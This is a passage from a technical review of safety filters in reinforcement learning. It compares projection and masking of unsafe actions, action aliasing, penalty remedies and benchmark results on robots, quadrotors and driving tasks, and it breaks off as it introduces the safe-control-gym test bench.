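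Gros and colleagues recommend skipping the projection here and searching the safe set directly for the action with the best value. That search can be slow because a learned critic may have many local peaks. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, keep the projection but change how it measures distance, weighting each direction by how sharply the critic curves along it. In the example, this gives exactly $(0.1, 0.9)$. They prove that the result is optimal when the critic is a quadratic function of the action, and they bound the loss when it isn't. The safety guarantee is unaffected because the constraint stays the same. In their simulated quadrotor flights, the weighted projection lost less value than the ordinary one and was still fast enough for real-time use.

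Methods that train a policy directly can account for the projection if they compute the update correctly. For deterministic policies, Gros and colleagues show that the update needs the projection's Jacobian, as in the built-in formula above. Evaluating the critic at the executed action but omitting the Jacobian generally biases the update.

When a policy is stochastic, meaning it draws its actions at random, projection concentrates probability on the edge of the safe set, so the executed action no longer has an ordinary probability density that the algorithm could differentiate. Gros and colleagues prove that the algorithm can use the density of the *proposed* action together with the advantage of the *executed* one. The naive record in the Munich benchmark amounts to the same thing, so the proof gives a theoretical reason for keeping the proposal in the record when training an on-policy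 algorithm. Gros and colleagues illustrated the method on a system with two state variables, but did not run an uncorrected version for comparison.

Markgraf and colleagues then proved that the optimal value is the same whether the projection is placed in the environment or inside the policy. A policy earns the same reward in both arrangements because the system receives the same actions, and projection in the environment leaves a policy's actions unchanged if they are already safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also treats the filter as part of a "bubble-wrapped" environment. But training on continuous actions rarely finds the optimal policy, so the practical question is how each arrangement affects learning.

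### Action aliasing in two dimensions

Suppose an action has two components, each in $[-1,1]$, and the verified safe set is the square in which both lie between −0.4 and 0.4. Projection moves the proposals $(0.5, 0.1)$ and $(0.9, 0.1)$ to the same point, $(0.4, 0.1)$, so both earn the same reward, although the second was five times as far from the safe set.

The proposals that projection maps to the same point on the edge of the safe set form that point's normal cone, which contains the directions that lead straight away from the set. On a flat side there is only one such direction, at a right angle to the side. At a corner of the square, every direction in a quarter circle qualifies, so all proposals with both components above 0.4 land on the corner $(0.4, 0.4)$. If an untrained policy proposes actions uniformly at random, 16% are safe, 48% land on the four sides, and 36% land on the four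 corner points.

Now let the value of an executed action be $-(a_1-0.1)^2 - (a_2-0.3)^2$, so the best action, $(0.1, 0.3)$, lies well inside the square. A policy that proposes $(0.9, 0.1)$ should lower the first component and raise the second.

With a hidden projection, a critic that has learned the true values is flat in the first component, because lowering that component from 0.9 to 0.8 changes nothing. Its slope in the second component is 0.4. The policy climbs to $(0.9, 0.3)$ and stops there. The system receives $(0.4, 0.3)$, which has a value of −0.09 instead of 0. Markgraf and colleagues call such a critic flat-lining.

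With a built-in projection, the critic's slope at the executed action $(0.4, 0.1)$ is $(-0.6, 0.4)$, which correctly points into the square. But the update multiplies it by the Jacobian:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.6 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Jacobian has two rows but only rank one, so it passes on the gradient in only one direction. The policy gets the same update as before and stops at the same place. For a proposal beyond a corner, such as $(0.9, 0.8)$, every entry of the Jacobian is zero and the policy learns nothing from that state. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021), named after this problem, presents a method that separates the policy update from constraint handling. The method improves the action within the allowed set and then trains the network to reproduce the improved action, so no gradient has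 to pass through a projection.

With a perfect critic, the two arrangements thus lose exactly the same information. In practice, the critic for a hidden projection is a neural network fitted to limited data. It doesn't reproduce the flat region exactly, and the remaining slope may lead the policy back to the safe set. A built-in projection lacks this benefit because the computer calculates the Jacobian exactly and removes the perpendicular direction every time. Markgraf and colleagues therefore predicted that aliasing would harm the built-in version more.

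The same difficulty arises in training with differentiable simulators, where the reward's gradient flows back through the simulated physics. The gradient must also pass through the projection to reach the policy, even if the projection is placed in the environment. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes how the gradient passes through the safety layer.

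### Why the placement doesn't matter for A2C

A2C (advantage actor-critic) is an on-policy algorithm with a stochastic policy. Its critic $v(s)$ estimates the value of a state and takes no action as input. To judge an action, A2C adds up, over the following steps, discounted terms of the form

$$\delta = r + \gamma\,v(s') - v(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. Rewards and states are the same wherever the programmer puts the projection. The remaining ingredient is the probability of the proposed action, which by the result of Gros and colleagues is the right one to use for a built-in projection too. Every quantity in the update therefore agrees. Markgraf and colleagues prove that two A2C agents that start with the same parameters stay identical throughout training, so a programmer gains nothing by building the projection in. Aliasing still affects both, since all proposals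 in a normal cone earn the same advantage on average.

TD3 differs because its critic takes the action as an input. With projection in the environment, the critic learns about the proposed actions, including unsafe ones, while with projection inside the policy it learns only about safe actions. The updates therefore differ from the start, and the agents may learn different policies. The proofs cover algorithms that follow directly from the basic policy-gradient formula. Markgraf and colleagues left out PPO and SAC, whose extra modifications would need longer derivations.

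### Remedies that reach the edge and remedies that reach the interior

The usual remedy for a hidden projection is an intervention penalty, for which *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) lists three designs: a constant amount, an amount proportional to the correction, and one tailored to the particular filter. A constant penalty lowers the critic equally everywhere outside the safe set, so it is still flat there. A penalty that grows with the correction gives it a slope. Markgraf and colleagues used

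$$h = w\,\lVert a - P(a)\rVert^2,$$

where the weight $w$ sets the strength. In the example, the proposal $(0.9, 0.3)$ costs $0.25w$, and moving towards the square reduces the cost. Once inside, the policy follows the critic's ordinary slope to $(0.1, 0.3)$.

Changing the reward can't repair a projection built into the policy, because the Jacobian removes the perpendicular component of the critic's gradient whatever the critic has learned. Earlier researchers therefore bypassed the critic and added the squared distance $h$ directly to the policy's loss, a term that Markgraf and colleagues call the per-sample loss. It pulls an unsafe proposal straight towards the edge, but the pull fades to zero there, so the policy gets no further. In the example it ends up at $(0.4, 0.3)$, which is the action the system was already receiving. The per-sample loss also covers only the current step, so it doesn't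 penalise an action for leading to states where the layer has to intervene repeatedly.

Their own proposal is a penalty critic, a second network that learns the discounted sum of all future penalties for a proposal. Its training target is

$$y = w\,\lVert a - P(a)\rVert^2 + \gamma\,q_{\text{pen}}(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next proposal. The policy then follows the built-in update minus the slope of the penalty critic. That slope does not pass through the projection's Jacobian, so it survives in the perpendicular direction.

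Markgraf and colleagues illustrated the remedies by updating a single action 50 times for one fixed state. The per-sample loss moved the action to the edge of the safe set, and the penalty critic moved it inside. In theory, the penalty critic's slope also fades to zero as a proposed action approaches the edge from outside, but a neural network smooths the function there, which probably helps the policy cross it. Inside the set, the penalty critic can still have a slope, because an action near the edge may make later corrections more likely.

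### Four tasks, two algorithms

The experiments used four simulated tasks:

- Two were again balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, with the pendulum's action limit now 8 instead of 30.
- In the energy task, which comes from Walter and colleagues, the agent controls a battery and a heat pump in a building. It should keep the indoor temperature near a set point and the electricity bill low, without leaving the range of 18 to 24 degrees. It observes 23 numbers, including forecasts of prices, weather and solar power.
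- In the navigation task, a point-shaped robot looks for the shortest path to a goal among three obstacles, at least one of which always lies between start and goal.

Markgraf and colleagues tuned the learning settings on unprotected agents and used the same settings for every version. They trained each version seven times and tested every trained agent on ten random seeds. For the remedies, they tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. Their main charts show interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results to keep a few failed runs from distorting them.

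The next table shows the plain mean returns for TD3 from the paper's appendix. If a remedy has a weight, the table gives its return at the best of the four weights. Higher (less negative) returns are better. The last column gives the training time of the built-in versions as a multiple of the training time of the unmodified hidden version.

| Task | Hidden | Hidden, reward penalty | Built in | Built in, per-sample loss | Built in, penalty critic | Time, built in |
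|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 5.5–6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 9.0–12.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.3–12.5 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6–3.7 |

Without remedies, the hidden projection clearly outperformed the built-in one on three of the four tasks, and the two performed almost equally on the pendulum. Several training runs with the built-in projection never converged. These results agree with the prediction that an exact Jacobian does more damage than an imperfect critic.

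The ranking changes when remedies are added, with at least one improved version of projection inside the policy matching or beating projection in the environment with a reward penalty on every task. Statistical tests confirmed this. The quadrotor result was a draw, because projection in the environment had a better mean by only 1.5, while the standard deviations were 10 to 12.

Putting the projection inside the policy makes training take 3 to 12 times as long, because the projection has to be differentiated. The increase is smallest on the navigation task because its layer only has to keep a point (the action) inside a set, while the other layers have to keep a whole set of possible next states inside another set. Markgraf and colleagues expect faster differentiable solvers to narrow the gap. The slowdown doesn't affect a finished policy, which needs only the projected action and no gradient.

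Choosing the best weight after seeing the results favours the remedies, because they had four attempts and the unmodified versions had one. The reward penalty is very sensitive to the weight. On the pendulum, its mean return fell from −13.2 at a weight of 0.1 to −45.5 at a weight of 2, while the mean return with the per-sample loss stayed between −8.1 and −8.8 at all four weights.

The reward penalty also lowered TD3's mean return on the pendulum and energy tasks at every weight tested, although on the energy task it reduced corrections from 17 per simulated day to 3 or fewer. Krasowski and colleagues had warned of this kind of trade-off, and these results weaken their general advice to include a penalty where possible.

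### Where the best safe action lies

Whether the penalty critic or the per-sample loss works better depends on how closely the task's goal aligns with safety. In the balancing tasks, where the safe region surrounds the goal, the best action is often inside the verified safe set, but the per-sample loss only moves actions as far as its edge. This would explain why the penalty critic did better on the quadrotor, scoring −44.3 against −49.3. In the energy task, comfort favours a temperature well within the limits, while keeping the bill low can favour one near them, and the penalty critic came out slightly ahead.

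In the navigation task the best action is usually unsafe, because the direct route runs through an obstacle. The best safe action then lies on the edge of the safe set, and the per-sample loss moves the policy's action to that edge and no further. This plausibly explains why it scored −26.1 against −31.0 for the penalty critic, but the evidence comes from only one task of this kind, where returns had standard deviations of about 20 across episodes.

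A2C's results are similar. Its unmodified hidden and built-in versions produced identical results in all four tasks, as the theory requires. On the pendulum, the best reward penalty raised its mean return from −177 to −24.6, and the best per-sample loss raised it to −7.1. On the quadrotor, the reward penalty did better than the per-sample loss, raising the return from −66.1 to −50.3. The per-sample results for A2C on the energy task are unusable because that column repeats TD3's numbers exactly, probably because of a copying error.

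On the navigation task, every remedy made A2C worse. The unmodified agent scored −19.5, better than any version of TD3 and without the overhead of a built-in projection. With a reward penalty of weight 1 or 2, the agent scored −50 or lower and still needed 100 corrections per episode, apparently one at every step. The penalty made the agent less able to reach the goal efficiently and did not teach it to avoid corrections.

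Markgraf and colleagues recommend the hidden projection as a strong baseline, particularly when a good penalty weight is hard to find. They suggest the improved built-in versions when the gain in reward justifies the extra computing time.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured how much a policy can come to depend on a hidden projection. In their hardest simulated task, three robots have to cross an arena with four obstacles. A projection based on control barrier functions prevented all collisions during training. After they removed it, agents trained with SAC still reached all their goals but collided in 98.3% of episodes. According to Gadipudi and colleagues, aliasing had led the critic to overvalue unsafe proposals, since the filter had always corrected them before they did any harm.

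They also tested an existing method that adds penalties for interventions and for approaching obstacles to the same SAC agent. Collisions without the filter fell to 44%, but only 11% of the robots reached their goals, because every route through a crowded crossing passes close to an obstacle. The navigation task had the same problem in a milder form.

Learning only from the executed actions worked much better. Gadipudi and colleagues used implicit Q-learning, which never evaluates its critic on actions missing from the data, and the trained policy had a collision rate of 8% without the filter. To cover dangerous situations that the filter had kept out of the training data, they also generated artificial near-collision states and trained the policy to imitate the filter's response to them. The resulting policy had no collisions in 300 test episodes, and 93% of the robots reached their goals.

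## Projecting onto the edge of the safe set or mapping into its interior

Action aliasing comes from always executing the closest safe action. The safety guarantee holds for any rule that always returns a verified action, and a policy that is still learning can adapt its proposals to whatever rule the layer applies. Engineers can therefore choose a rule that makes learning easier.

Most of the alternatives move a proposal along the straight line toward a point in the middle of the safe set. Suppose again that an action has two components, each in $[-1,1]$, but the verified safe set now contains the actions whose components both lie between −0.4 and 0.4 and differ by at most 0.4. This is the square from the previous section with two corners cut off, a hexagon with corners at $(0.4,0.4)$, $(0,0.4)$, $(-0.4,0)$, $(-0.4,-0.4)$, $(0,-0.4)$ and $(0.4,0)$. Sets like this arise when the components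 interact, as on a drone, where a difference in thrust between the left and right propellers causes a roll.

The table gives the executed action for an unsafe and a safe proposal under four rules.

| Rule | Proposed (0.9, −0.3) | Proposed (0.2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection to the closest point | (0.4, 0) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| α-projection | (0.3, −0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Radial squashing | (0.299, −0.100) | (0.185, 0.092) |
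| Ray mask | (0.27, −0.09) | (0.08, 0.04) |

Projection maps every proposal in the wedge beyond the corner $(0.4,0)$ to that corner. α-projection moves the proposal towards the centre until it meets the hexagon, so proposals in different directions end at different points and the policy loses only information about distance. Radial squashing and the ray mask also keep the direction, but they rescale each line outwards from the centre, so no two proposals receive the same action. Both are forms of masking and, like the box-shaped mask in the Munich benchmark, they change safe proposals too.

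### Thirteen algorithms and constraints known in advance

Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, compared rules of both kinds on four simulated robots. Reacher is a two-joint arm, Hopper is a single leg with three joints, and Walker2d and HalfCheetah are running robots with six joints each. The actions are joint torques. Besides the usual limit on each joint, the researchers added twelve constraints on combinations of joints. Some cap the combined size of the torques, such as $a_1^2 + a_2^2 \le 0.05$ on Reacher. Others cap the total mechanical power, which is the sum of each torque times the speed of its joint, and some also depend on the joint angles.

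The researchers chose all of these constraints in advance as formulas that a program can evaluate from the current joint angles and speeds, so no verifier has to predict the robot's next state or compute an invariant set. A Hopper that respects its power limit can still fall over. Zero torque satisfies all twelve constraints, so the allowed set is never empty. By contrast, switching off the motors isn't a safe option for a drone in flight, because it would crash. The benchmark therefore tests how well agents learn under each rule, but not whether a verifier could supply the sets or whether the robot would be safe inside them.

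Nine of the algorithms were versions of TD3 and four were versions of SAC. Each trained with ten random seeds, for 300,000 steps on Reacher and a million on the other robots. The table shows the mean reward under four of the constraints. In the rows marked "penalty", the researchers added a term that grows with how far a proposed action is from satisfying the constraint.

| Algorithm | Reacher, torque | HalfCheetah, power | Hopper, power and angle | Walker2d, power and angle |
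|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, critic trained on executed actions | −4.65 | 6062 | 987 | 856 |
| TD3, hidden projection | 17.81 | 8255 | 3179 | 3959 |
| TD3, hidden projection, penalty | 19.70 | 8475 | 3261 | 4102 |
| TD3, α-projection | 18.46 | 9165 | 3260 | 3377 |
| TD3, radial squashing | 18.76 | 8736 | 3251 | 3467 |
| SAC, hidden projection | 18.84 | 9448 | 3257 | 3828 |
| SAC, hidden projection, penalty | 19.45 | 9973 | 2992 | 4127 |
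| SAC, α-projection | 18.97 | 9646 | 2867 | 4105 |
| SAC, radial squashing | 15.69 | 7904 | 3300 | 3961 |

The hidden projection, which Kasaura and colleagues had included as a simple baseline, did surprisingly well. With SAC, this baseline, either with or without the penalty, placed among the best three algorithms under ten of the twelve constraints. Markgraf and colleagues later also found that a hidden projection is hard to beat.

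The weakest algorithm, in the first row, was the baseline in several earlier papers, which probably made their new methods look better than they were. It trains the critic only on executed actions, then uses the critic's slope at the policy's own proposal, which may be unsafe. The critic has no data on unsafe actions, so its slope there is a guess. In effect, the algorithm follows Krasowski and colleagues' recommendation to record the executed action when training off-policy. Doing so did no harm on their two balancing tasks, but the Hopper and Walker2d results suggest that the advice doesn't carry over to robots with more joints and tighter limits.

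Mapping into the interior had no general advantage. With TD3, the penalised hidden projection scored higher than radial squashing under nine of the twelve constraints, and with SAC under eight, although many of the gaps are within the noise. One plausible reason is that a robot running under a power cap earns most by using its whole allowance. Its best action then lies on the edge, which radial squashing approaches but never reaches, because its scaling factor

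$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lVert a-c\rVert}{\lVert b-c\rVert}\right)$$

stays below 1. Here $c$ is the centre of the set and $b$ the point where the line from $c$ through the proposal $a$ crosses the edge. SAC with radial squashing also failed on one Reacher constraint, with a reward of −2.26 where the penalised hidden projection got 18.49. Kasaura and colleagues couldn't explain this and left it for later work.

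SAC rewards the policy for randomness, so it needs the probability density of the executed action, and any rule inside the policy requires extra mathematics to compute it. Radial squashing transforms the action space smoothly, so a standard formula gives the new density. α-projection concentrates probability on the edge, so the researchers computed one density for the interior and another for the edge. They concluded that projection to the closest point may not allow such a calculation, since it can collapse a whole region into a single corner.

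The hidden projection ran faster, as it did in the experiments by Markgraf and colleagues. A projection built into the network as an optimisation layer was so slow on the three running and hopping robots that Kasaura and colleagues had to repeat the comparison with batches of 16 states instead of 100 or 256. Even with the smaller batches, the optimisation layer did not consistently outperform the hidden projection. α-projection and radial squashing were much faster than optimisation layers, but with SAC their run times were still 140–150% longer than that of the penalised hidden projection.

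### Three masks for sets that are not boxes

The largest box with sides parallel to the axes that fits into the example hexagon is 0.4 wide and 0.4 high. It covers only a third of the hexagon, so the box-shaped mask would rule out two thirds of the safe actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) develops three masks that can use the whole hexagon and works out how each affects the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the network.

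The ray mask scales each line from the centre so that the edge of the action space lands on the edge of the safe set:

$$a^{\text{safe}} = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a-c),$$

where $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{all}}$ are the distances from the centre $c$ to the two edges in the direction of $a$. For the proposal $(0.9,-0.3)$ the line leaves the hexagon at $(0.3,-0.1)$ and the action space at $(1,-0.33)$. The ratio of the distances is 0.3, which gives $(0.27,-0.09)$.

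The ray mask is one-to-one and doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so the term that corrects the probability density for the stretching drops out of PPO's gradient, leaving the same gradient as for the unmasked proposal. As with A2C and projection, it doesn't matter for PPO whether the mask is in the environment or in the policy.

The generator mask builds every safe action from a few fixed arrows. The hexagon consists of all sums

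$$\beta_1 \begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0\end{pmatrix} + \beta_2 \begin{pmatrix}0\\0.2\end{pmatrix} + \beta_3 \begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad -1 \le \beta_i \le 1.$$

Sets of this form are called zonotopes and the arrows their generators. The policy outputs the three numbers $\beta_1,\beta_2,\beta_3$ instead of the two action components, and whatever it picks is safe. Several picks can produce the same action: both $(0.75,-0.75,0)$ and $(0.5,-1,0.25)$ give $(0.15,-0.15)$. The mask is therefore not one-to-one, but if the policy draws $\beta$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the action is normally distributed too, and Stolz and colleagues could write down its gradient with respect to $\mu$:

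$$G^{T}(G\Sigma G^{T})^{-1}(a^{\text{safe}} - c - G\mu),$$

where the columns of the matrix $G$ are the arrows. In the example, this gradient has no component along $(1,1,-1)$, the direction in which $\beta$ can change without changing the action, so the update ignores differences that had no effect.

The distributional mask works like masking a list of actions. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the hexagon and scales up the rest. Unlike the other two masks, it ensures that safe actions keep their relative probabilities. The scaling factor is the integral of the policy's density over the safe set. Stolz and colleagues couldn't compute the gradient of this integral for zonotopes, so they treated the integral as a constant.

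A one-dimensional example shows how leaving out the scaling factor affects PPO. Suppose the safe set is $[-0.4,0.4]$, the policy is a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, and an update moves its mean from 0.9 to 0.8. The unmasked density at the action 0.4 rises 90-fold, but the share of the distribution inside the safe set rises 110-fold, so the masked policy's density at 0.4 falls to about 0.8 times its old value. PPO's ratio of new to old probability is therefore 90 without the scaling factor and 0.8 with it. Stolz and colleagues give the omission of this factor as a possible reason for the mask's slightly worse convergence.

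### What the masks gained and what they cost

Stolz and colleagues trained PPO with each mask on four tasks. In the first, a point has to reach a goal behind a circular obstacle. In the second and third, a quadrotor has to stay in place, moving only in a vertical plane in one task and in full 3D in the other. On these three tasks the mask contains only safe actions. For the quadrotors, they solve an optimisation problem at each step to find a large zonotope of actions that keeps every possible next state inside a robust control invariant set. The fourth task is Walker2d with a cap on the overall size of the torques, which is known in advance, like the constraints Kasaura and colleagues used.

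The comparison methods were unprotected PPO and sampled replacement, but not projection. Each method had 50 automatic tuning trials per task and was trained with ten seeds. The table gives the mean return of the final policies, with training hours in brackets.

| Method | Obstacle | Quadrotor, 2D | Quadrotor, 3D | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no layer | −71.0 (0.05) | −0.80 (1.05) | −1.00 (0.49) | 1.2 (0.35) |
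| Sampled replacement | −60.2 (0.82) | −0.25 (2.78) | −0.68 (1.77) | 235 (0.88) |
| Ray mask | −20.5 (0.87) | −0.26 (3.14) | −0.63 (2.03) | 1942 (0.96) |
| Generator mask | 18.6 (0.70) | −0.25 (2.53) | −0.68 (1.53) | 1444 (0.56) |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 (1.62) | −0.23 (4.08) | −0.66 (3.13) | not run (about 60) |

All the masks beat unprotected PPO on every task and started from higher rewards. On the obstacle task they converged much faster. On the 2D quadrotor, three of the ten unprotected runs never converged, and on the 3D quadrotor unprotected PPO learned nothing useful.

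Random replacement did as well as the masks on the two quadrotors, consistent with its good results in the Munich benchmark, but it fell far behind on the obstacle task and Walker2d. From the three safety tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking beats replacement when the safe set isn't too small a part of the action space. The safe set made up 70% of the space on the obstacle task and about a quarter on the quadrotors. Walker2d doesn't fit this pattern, because the masks had a large lead there even though only 8% of the action space is allowed. A better explanation may be that the quadrotors' safe region surrounds their goal, as in the Munich benchmark, so a random safe action does little harm. Walking and steering around an obstacle require a particular action, and random replacement discards the policy's choice.

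The Walker2d results also give a rough estimate of the reward lost to the constraint itself. PPO without the cap earned a reward of 2178, about 12% more than the ray mask, but only 0.05% of its actions would have met the cap. The standard deviation between runs was about 1,000 for both, so the loss could be larger or smaller.

Every layer slowed training. The generator mask took 1.6 times as long as unprotected PPO on Walker2d, 2.4 and 3.1 times as long on the quadrotors, and about 16 times as long on the obstacle task, where unprotected PPO finishes in under three minutes. Most of this time goes into computing the safe set, which replacement also needs. The generator mask itself adds only a matrix multiplication. The ray mask solves a small linear program to find the edge of the zonotope, and took 20% to 70% longer than the generator mask.

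The distributional mask is the slowest because it draws each action by a random walk inside the safe set, and the number of steps is the cube of the number of action components. The walk takes 8 steps for two components and 216 for the six joints of Walker2d, where the mask would have taken about 170 times as long as plain PPO.

Stolz and colleagues recommend the generator mask when the safe set is a zonotope with a fixed number of generators, and the ray mask otherwise. The number of generators also matters. On Walker2d, they approximated the round torque limit with 36 generators, so the policy had to choose 36 numbers to control six joints. In early tests with a coarser approximation of 12 generators, the generator mask beat the ray mask.

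They judged that the distributional mask needed more work. In a follow-up, *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) estimate the missing integral from two boxes, the largest one inside the safe set and the smallest one around it. The integral over a box has an exact formula that PPO can differentiate. They also replace most of the random walks by drawing ordinary samples from the policy and keeping the first safe one. The layer starts a walk only after a set number of unsafe samples. The more accurate estimates significantly improved performance on three benchmark tasks.

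### Ray masking on robot arms

Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, applied the ray mask to robot arms with seven joints that reach between obstacles. Nobody can write down the safe set of such an arm as a formula, so their layer finds one by sampling. At each step it draws 1,024 joint positions around the current one, uses a physics simulator to check which of them would collide, and cuts off the colliding parts with planes until the remaining polytope passes a statistical test. The mask then shortens the proposed movement along a ray from the arm's current position, so the arm keeps its direction and slows down as it approaches an obstacle.

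The guarantee is weaker than that of a verified safe set because the polytope may contain some unsafe actions. With 99.5% confidence, at most 2% of its volume is in collision. Applying this bound to a single movement requires assuming that the policy picks its action uniformly from the polytope. The obstacles also have to stand still or move only occasionally.

The baseline was RAIL, an earlier safeguard that predicts the arm's motion with a simplified model and corrects unsafe plans by solving an optimisation problem. Both safeguards protected the same policy, which was trained on demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, in 200 simulated episodes of moving a can out of a cluttered bin.

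| Layer | Task success | Time steps in collision | Steps per episode | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 | – |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 | 22.5% |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 | 54.2% |

X-Safe lost 7 percentage points of success, while RAIL lost 20. X-Safe also had fewer collisions, although it intervened more than twice as often. Most of its corrections are small and slow the arm near obstacles, whether or not the proposed movement was dangerous. In the 4% of steps where no polytope passed the test in time, a fallback moved the arm to the centre of the best polytope found so far. When the researchers made the arm stop instead, success dropped to 44% because the arm got stuck beside obstacles.

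On a real arm with an added obstacle, the unprotected policy succeeded in 52% of 25 runs and collided in every run. With X-Safe it succeeded in 44% and never collided, but successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54. It failed when the arm moved back and forth, as the policy pushed it towards the obstacle and the fallback pushed it away.

Beaudin and colleagues rejected projection to the closest point without testing it. They argued that it places every unsafe proposal on the surface of the polytope, so the arm would often have to work from positions close to a collision. This is plausible and matches Krasowski and colleagues' observation that drones using projection had fewer and fewer safe actions left. But the measurements show only that ray masking beat one competitor, which also used a different model of the robot. Neither policy had trained with its layer, so the results provide no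 evidence about action aliasing either.

### Two driving studies with opposite rankings

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cruise Control* (Keck, Zöllner and colleagues, 2021) compares masking with projection directly. The agent controls the acceleration of a car that follows another one. In each state, a formula for the safe following distance gives an upper limit for the acceleration, and regulations and the car's own limits narrow the range further, leaving an interval of safe accelerations.

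With only one action component, projecting means clipping, which replaces any value outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. The researchers tested clipping after the network (the hidden projection) and clipping as its last layer (the built-in projection). They compared both with ConstraintNet, an architecture from *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (2020) whose output always lies in a set that may change with each input. ConstraintNet produces a weight for each corner of the allowed set and outputs the weighted average of the corners. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with weights $w$ and $1-w$, the output is $wl + (1-w)u$, so ConstraintNet is a mask.

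The safe intervals prevented collisions, and ConstraintNet performed best. Krasowski and colleagues describe its lead over projection as slightly faster convergence. This result supports masking on a task with a very simple safe set. ConstraintNet becomes unwieldy as the number of action dimensions grows, because a box in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners, or 64 for a six-jointed robot. Kasaura and colleagues left it out of their benchmark partly for this reason.

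*Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) reports the reverse ranking. Wang's agent steers and accelerates a car on a motorway, and a projection based on control barrier functions corrects both actions. The traffic came from drone recordings of German motorways, cut into 3,000 scenarios of 40 seconds, of which 30% served as the test set. Wang compared the agent with an earlier one that chose among lane-change manoeuvres after its safety layer had removed the unsafe ones.

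| Agent on the test set | Collisions | Reached the goal | Collisions without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 3.07% | 83.36% | – |
| Projection | 0% | 93.22% | 29.27% |
| Projection, intervention penalty | 0% | 88.11% | 4.33% |
| Masked manoeuvres | 0% | 85.7% | 23% |

The projection agent reached the goal more often than the masked agent, by 7.5 percentage points without the penalty and 2.4 with it. Krasowski and colleagues caution that the masked agent had only three actions, which may account for the gap. The two agents also observed different things, and the masked one relied on a separate planner to turn manoeuvres into steering. The result is mainly evidence that a small set of actions restricts an agent, whichever safety layer checks them.

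The last column indicates how much each agent relied on its layer. After Wang removed the layers, the masked agent collided in 23% of scenarios, nearly as often as the one trained with plain projection. An agent that can never select a dangerous manoeuvre does not learn that the manoeuvre is dangerous. Adding a penalty that grew with the size of the correction brought the projection agent's collision rate without the layer close to that of the unprotected agent.

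### What a mask requires of the safe set

A ray mask needs a convex safe set, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The set also needs a known centre and an edge that a program can find quickly. The generator mask needs the set to be a zonotope. In practice, the verifier searches for a large set of the right shape inside the true safe set, and the policy cannot choose any action outside that shape, even a safe one. On the 2D quadrotor, a search restricted to boxes often found no solution, while hexagons worked.

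Driving often breaks the convexity requirement. A car that can pass an obstacle on the left or right has two separate sets of safe steering angles, and a ray from any centre would cross the unsafe gap between them. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an extension of ConstraintNet that proposes one action in each region and uses a score to choose between them. The improved distributional mask can handle separate regions by covering them with many small boxes, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of action components.

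Repeated sampling, which Ceusters and colleagues used in their energy study, works for a set of any shape but can get stuck. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025) addresses this by adding a second learning objective that raises the share of acceptable proposals over time. Stolz and colleagues object that the computing time still has no limit, so their version switches to a random walk.

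Masking is worth this effort when the verifier can already describe the safe set well, the set excludes much of the action space, and the best safe action tends to lie in its interior. The obstacle task and the robot arms come closest to meeting these conditions. If the best action lies on the edge, as it probably does for a robot running under a power cap, a hidden projection with a penalty does at least as well and is simpler to build. Walter and colleagues tested both rules on three control tasks in differentiable simulators. After they adapted each rule to this kind of training, the protected agents matched or outperformed the unprotected ones.

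## safe-control-gym: one test bench for controllers and reinforcement learning

Nearly every comparison so far ran on tasks that one team had assembled for its own paper. Brunke and colleagues found the same pattern in the literature they reviewed. Researchers who learn models of uncertain systems mostly tested on abstract numerical examples, those in safe reinforcement learning mostly used simulators or grid worlds, and only a minority published their code. In response, Angela Schoellig's group at the University of Toronto, to which the reviewers belonged, built a common test bench. This framework, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), is now the main one on which control researchers compare classical controllers, learning-based controllers and reinforcement learning.

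### What it adds to an ordinary learning environment

A reinforcement-learning agent needs only the next state and a reward for each action, and OpenAI's Gym interface had become the standard way to provide them. A classical controller or a predictive safety filter also needs the system's equations of motion and constraints. In safe-control-gym, Yuan and colleagues kept Gym's interface, so existing learning algorithms run unchanged, and added symbolic dynamics, explicit constraints and repeatable disturbances.

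Symbolic dynamics are equations that a program can evaluate, differentiate or pass to an optimisation solver. For a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane, they are

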